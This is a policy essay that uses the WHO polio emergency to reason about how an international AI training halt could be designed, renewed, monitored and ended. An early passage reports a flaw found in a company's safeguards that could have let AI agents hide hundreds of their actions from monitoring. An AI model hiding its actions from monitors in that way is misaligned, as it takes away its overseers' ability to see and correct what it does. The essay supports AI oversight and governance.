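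Both pauses were short partly because the company was fixing faults in how it contained its models, and engineers can close a gap in a network and test the repair within days. In August, by contrast, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment, and it gave no date for starting. Whether there is enough evidence of alignment to proceed is much closer to the question that a treaty would have to settle.

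OpenAI also needed no outside permission to stop or restart. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The pauses did not bind competitors either. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

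Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in 2026. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. Under an international halt, rival governments would probably insist on checking such fixes before letting a company restart.

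## What does the polio record imply for an indefinite AI halt?

OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about how well a halt would work after ten years. The polio emergency has lasted more than twelve years. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between that emergency and an AI halt. The closest work is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which cites the IHR. The argument below depends on how well the comparison holds.

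The polio record is a better guide to how institutions decay than to how governments would cheat on an AI halt. Governments mostly failed to follow the polio advice because of war, weak administration or neglect, but a government that broke an AI halt would probably do so on purpose and in secret.

### Easier to run, harder to protect

Ending polio takes constant work because every year's newborns need vaccinating. Janabi (2026) writes in *World Polio Day 2026 Message from WHO Regional Director for Africa* that it requires "sustained attention throughout the year". Much of that work falls to poor countries, some of them at war.

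An AI halt would mainly require people to refrain from something few of them could do anyway. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Scher estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI. The US and Chinese governments could therefore stop most of this work by enforcing laws at home. They would still have to inspect data centres and track chips, but they have the money and staff to do it.

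Having so few participants is also a weakness. The polio emergency has continued despite the Taliban's bans on door-to-door vaccination, but an AI halt would probably end if the United States or China left.

Cheating would also be harder to detect than polio. Most polio infections are silent, but laboratories can find the virus in sewage, and WHO publishes the results. A government could deliberately hide an AI project. Large training runs need thousands of chips, which are hard to conceal, but research often needs very few. According to Scher, developers produced about half of the innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would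 probably need more chips eventually, making it easier for inspectors to find.

The temptation to cheat may also grow. A government gains no advantage over its rivals by letting polio spread, but it could gain a great deal by training a powerful AI while they hold back. Better methods would reduce the number of chips it needed. Chips that companies buy to run existing models can also train new ones, and the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. But during a long halt, researchers would move to other work and investors would lose interest, which would make a secret project harder to staff. No good evidence shows which effect would be stronger.

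Vaccination and an AI halt both look least necessary when they are working. Polio managers eased off after the low of 2021 even though immunity was falling. They at least had sewage tests to detect the virus when it returned, whereas a successful AI halt might go years without any new sign of danger. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a technical body could partly fill this gap by testing models that developers trained within the limits. Those tests would show whether permitted models were becoming more capable, but not whether people could control a much stronger one.

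The largest difference is that the polio emergency has survived many failures, whereas an AI halt might not survive one. When wild virus re-established itself in Karachi in 2024, vaccinators could try again. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because its developer can copy it and nobody can yet prove to another government that every copy is gone. Such a model might need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run.

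### The odds of repeated renewal

Suppose an AI halt expires every three months unless governments renew it, and each renewal has a 0.98 probability of passing, regardless of earlier results. The polio emergency has passed 45 reviews since its first meeting. The probability that the halt would pass 45 renewals is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 0.40. If governments voted once a year instead, the probability of passing 12 renewals would be 0.98¹², or about 0.78.

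Yearly votes look much safer here only because the calculation assumes that each vote carries the same risk, however long it has been since the last one. That would be right if, say, one government tended to withhold its consent to win concessions on trade. But if the risk is that an election or a war changes a government's mind, a year leaves four times as much time for that as a quarter does. Each yearly vote would then pass with a probability of about 0.92, and the halt would last 12 years with a probability of about 0.38, no better than with quarterly votes.

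Renewals are also probably not independent. A government that opposed the halt would oppose it at every vote until it left office. But each renewal can also make the next one more routine, as seems to have happened with polio. If half of all halts were robust and always passed, while the other half were fragile and passed each vote with a probability of 0.96, the average at the first vote would still be 0.98, but the probability of passing 45 votes would rise from 0.40 to 0.58.

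Polio's 45 renewals in a row leave the true probability of renewal uncertain. Even if the votes were independent, that record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% per vote, at the 95% confidence level. Polio is also a biased example, because it attracts attention for having lasted so long. And an AI halt might need the consent of both the United States and China. If each independently had a 0.98 probability of agreeing at each vote, the probability of the halt passing 45 votes would be only 0.16.

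### How a fixed cap loosens

A halt can also weaken while it remains in force. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a fixed cap allows 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective training after five years. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations would then allow training equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Developers could therefore legally match the scale of the largest training runs of early 2026, which had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

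The tripling roughly matches a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. More recent estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. The lowest estimate is 1.6-fold, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the highest is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

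| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective training under a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | About 10× |
| Simple tripling | 3× | 243× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 7,776× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 100,000× |
| MIRI | 60× | About 780,000,000× |

Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which compounds to between 32 times and more than 300 million times over five years. No government could use figures this uncertain to set a five-year cap.

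The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach holds data and model size fixed, so it excludes improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers an important source of progress. MIRI's figure measures how quickly cheaper models match a level others have already reached. Developers can do this partly by training small models on the output of larger ones. During a halt, that method would stop helping once small models matched the best existing ones, so the sixtyfold rate is probably a poor guide to progress beyond them.

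Holding computation fixed should slow progress, because some new methods bring large gains only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at the very small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might have improved efficiency only twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold that ignored scale. Researchers disagree about how much this would matter under a halt. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the correction for scale is modest if AI companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

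A ban on research would slow progress much more. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and the yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion, Epoch AI's tenfold gain would shrink to about 1.26-fold a year. After five years, the cap would have loosened by a factor of about three instead of 100,000.

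The real slowdown could be smaller, because AI systems now do part of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A small secret team with a capable model might therefore achieve much more than its size suggests. A single discovery could also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals more than eight years of progress at the slow rate of 1.26-fold a year.

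### Lowering the limits on schedule

Governments would have to keep lowering both the cap and the size of cluster they leave unmonitored. In MIRI's draft that size is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If efficiency tripled every year, the monitoring threshold would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years. This would take little more than a year at Epoch AI's rate, and about twelve years at the slow rate of 1.26-fold a year. Without limits on research, inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

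The polio record supports giving someone the power to revise the rules of an AI halt. The committee could respond to vaccine-derived virus because it was free to change its advice, but adding that virus as a reason for the emergency also made the emergency harder to end. An AI halt should therefore separate changes that maintain the original protection from changes that extend the halt to new dangers, and set a higher voting threshold for the second kind.

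The polio effort had no numerical limit that fell on a schedule, so the case for one is an inference from the arithmetic. The limit could fall automatically each year, by an amount based on tests of permitted models, unless governments voted to stop it. By contrast, MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body tighten a threshold at once in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore restore the looser limit by not approving the change.

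### What should happen when nobody decides?

The polio record gives little support to the idea that a short expiry forces a real decision. The committee has reached the same conclusion every time, and nobody seems to have treated the recommendations as over during the gaps between extensions.

Those gaps did little visible harm because the advice was not binding. In a binding AI halt, a company could legally start an otherwise forbidden training run during a gap. The damage would depend on the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to reach dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing a pause around this interval, as the nuclear deal with Iran did. A 19-day gap, like the one in early 2026, would matter little if breakout took two years but could matter a lot if it took two months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that their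 draft leaves too short a breakout time by allowing existing chips to remain in use.

It therefore seems safer for the cap on training to continue unless governments end it, although the polio record involves non-binding rules and may not carry over to binding ones. MIRI's draft takes this approach, with unlimited duration and a review conference every three years. A state can leave on 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters.

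The default matters even more when decisions need consensus. Either the United States or China can then block a decision, which would end a halt that expires unless renewed but prolong one that continues unless ended. A halt that continues by default therefore needs some outside pressure, such as a duty to publish every year why the danger still exists, which exit conditions remain unmet and what would meet them. The polio committee has no such duty, and its published reasoning has become less explicit.

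### Conditions and levels

WHO's conditions for taking a country off its list are the best evidence in the polio record that a restriction should have written conditions for ending. A government can use them to work out when it will leave the list, and many have left. The emergency as a whole has no such condition and has never ended.

Any strict written condition for ending the polio emergency would still be unmet, because wild virus is spreading in Afghanistan. But a condition would at least have shown how far away the end was and made it harder to justify each extension by calling the next few months critical.

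The low case counts of 2021 also show the risk of choosing the wrong condition for ending an emergency. If the test had been a small number of cases, WHO might have ended the emergency while immunity was falling. A rule that ended an AI halt after ten years without an incident would have a similar flaw, because the absence of incidents might only mean that the halt was working. Governments would need evidence about why a stronger system would be safe. This is an inference from polio, and the hard problem of deciding what evidence is enough remains unsolved.

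Graded levels would make the exit from a halt less abrupt. The polio committee could reclassify countries as their risk changed, while the single global status could not reflect those changes. An AI halt could move from a full ban to supervised training slightly beyond the best existing models, and then to ordinary licensing. Each level would need its own clear instructions, which the American colour-coded alerts never gave the public.

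Polio can't show whether such steps would be safe for AI. Barnett points out that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments might not recognise the last safe level until they had passed it. Each step would also give companies something to lobby for.

### From emergency to ordinary law

The polio committee discussed replacing the emergency with standing recommendations and then dropped the subject. This supports planning such a transition before an emergency starts, because any time after that can seem like the wrong time to make it. It isn't evidence on whether binding rules would work better, since standing recommendations are no more binding than temporary ones. The evidence for binding rules comes from other cases, such as banks' long compliance with sanctions on Iran.

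The negotiations for a pandemic treaty after COVID-19 are a more direct warning about delay. The treaty weakened during the talks, and the health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin told Michigan Public (2023) why: "Political will faded. Memories faded." Governments still adopted an agreement in May 2025, so fading attention delayed and weakened the rules but did not prevent them.

Governments could therefore write the permanent rules for an AI halt in advance and have them take effect with the halt or on a fixed date soon afterwards. These would have to include limits on research, which Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need. But governments have the most time to negotiate before the alarm, when they have less reason to agree than they will afterwards. A conditional halt reduces this problem because governments that sign it give up little until the trigger,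 but the problem doesn't disappear.

### Monitoring and money

The polio record supports independent monitoring more strongly than any other design choice. Without independent surveys, managers would have had only the official tallies, which greatly undercounted missed children. Some measures were not monitored at all. For example, nobody was responsible for checking vaccination before travel, so it is impossible to say whether compliance has declined. But monitoring alone was not enough, since the Independent Monitoring Board was also wrongly optimistic in 2023.

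We have to infer from other fields how well monitoring would work against deliberate concealment. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, much as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is to pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has done, awarding them more than $2 billion since 2010.

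MIRI's draft would let inspectors visit a suspected secret site only if every member of the Executive Council agreed. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites, which is a serious gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such an inspection, although no state has ever requested one. The two powers would still spy on each other, which may work better than a neutral panel, but other countries would have to trust what those two chose to share.

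The polio record also strongly supports secure funding. Aid cuts weakened both surveillance and outbreak response, while money set aside in advance helped Congolese teams respond faster.

Under MIRI's draft, members of the Executive Council would pay assessed contributions, which are safer than voluntary pledges. But the council would have only two members at first, and either could cripple the inspectors by not paying. A reserve covering several years, or a fee on every AI chip sold, would better protect their funding. Neither idea comes from the polio campaign, which has always depended on donors.

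### Will it erode, or will it never end?

Some people fear that an AI halt would gradually collapse. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence and society to become more dependent on AI, both of which would make restraint harder. These pressures might continue during a halt if people could keep using existing models. The polio record suggests another danger, which is that officials mistake a quiet period for safety.

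The polio record also contains evidence that effort doesn't inevitably decline. The Congolese response improved more than a decade into the emergency, and political attention in Pakistan recovered after the 2024 election. Rich governments enforcing a halt through criminal law against a few companies should find it easier to keep up their effort than health ministries do. They are more likely to leave the halt deliberately than to let it lapse, and good administration can't prevent them from leaving.

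The opposite fear is that a halt would entrench power or continue after the reason for it has gone. MIRI's draft would let officials track chips, interview researchers and monitor where they work, and, as a last resort, allow military strikes on AI facilities. Only the United States and China would hold vetoes. Existing AI companies might also benefit, since they could keep selling their current models while the law stopped newcomers from training better ones.

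Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, placing them under multilateral control and making their use transparent. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near and somebody could control it, and weaker otherwise. It also doesn't show that governments would give the powers back.

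The polio emergency is weak evidence about the abuse of power, because WHO can't force countries to follow its recommendations. It is better evidence that an emergency can continue because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. France and the United States have shown that coercive emergency powers can also last and spread to new uses. The risk of an irreversible mistake with AI deserves weight, but it could be used to justify every extension of a halt.

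Governments could address both fears by giving different powers different defaults. The cap on training and the monitoring of large chip clusters would continue until governments agreed that developers had met the exit conditions. The powers that intrude most on individuals, such as compulsory interviews and searches of researchers' computers, would expire every year unless national legislatures renewed them, and courts would review how officials used them. The French record suggests that such votes would at least improve the safeguards. But limits on research keep the cap from loosening quickly, so if a legislature let the research powers lapse, governments would have to lower the cap faster or accept that the halt was getting weaker.
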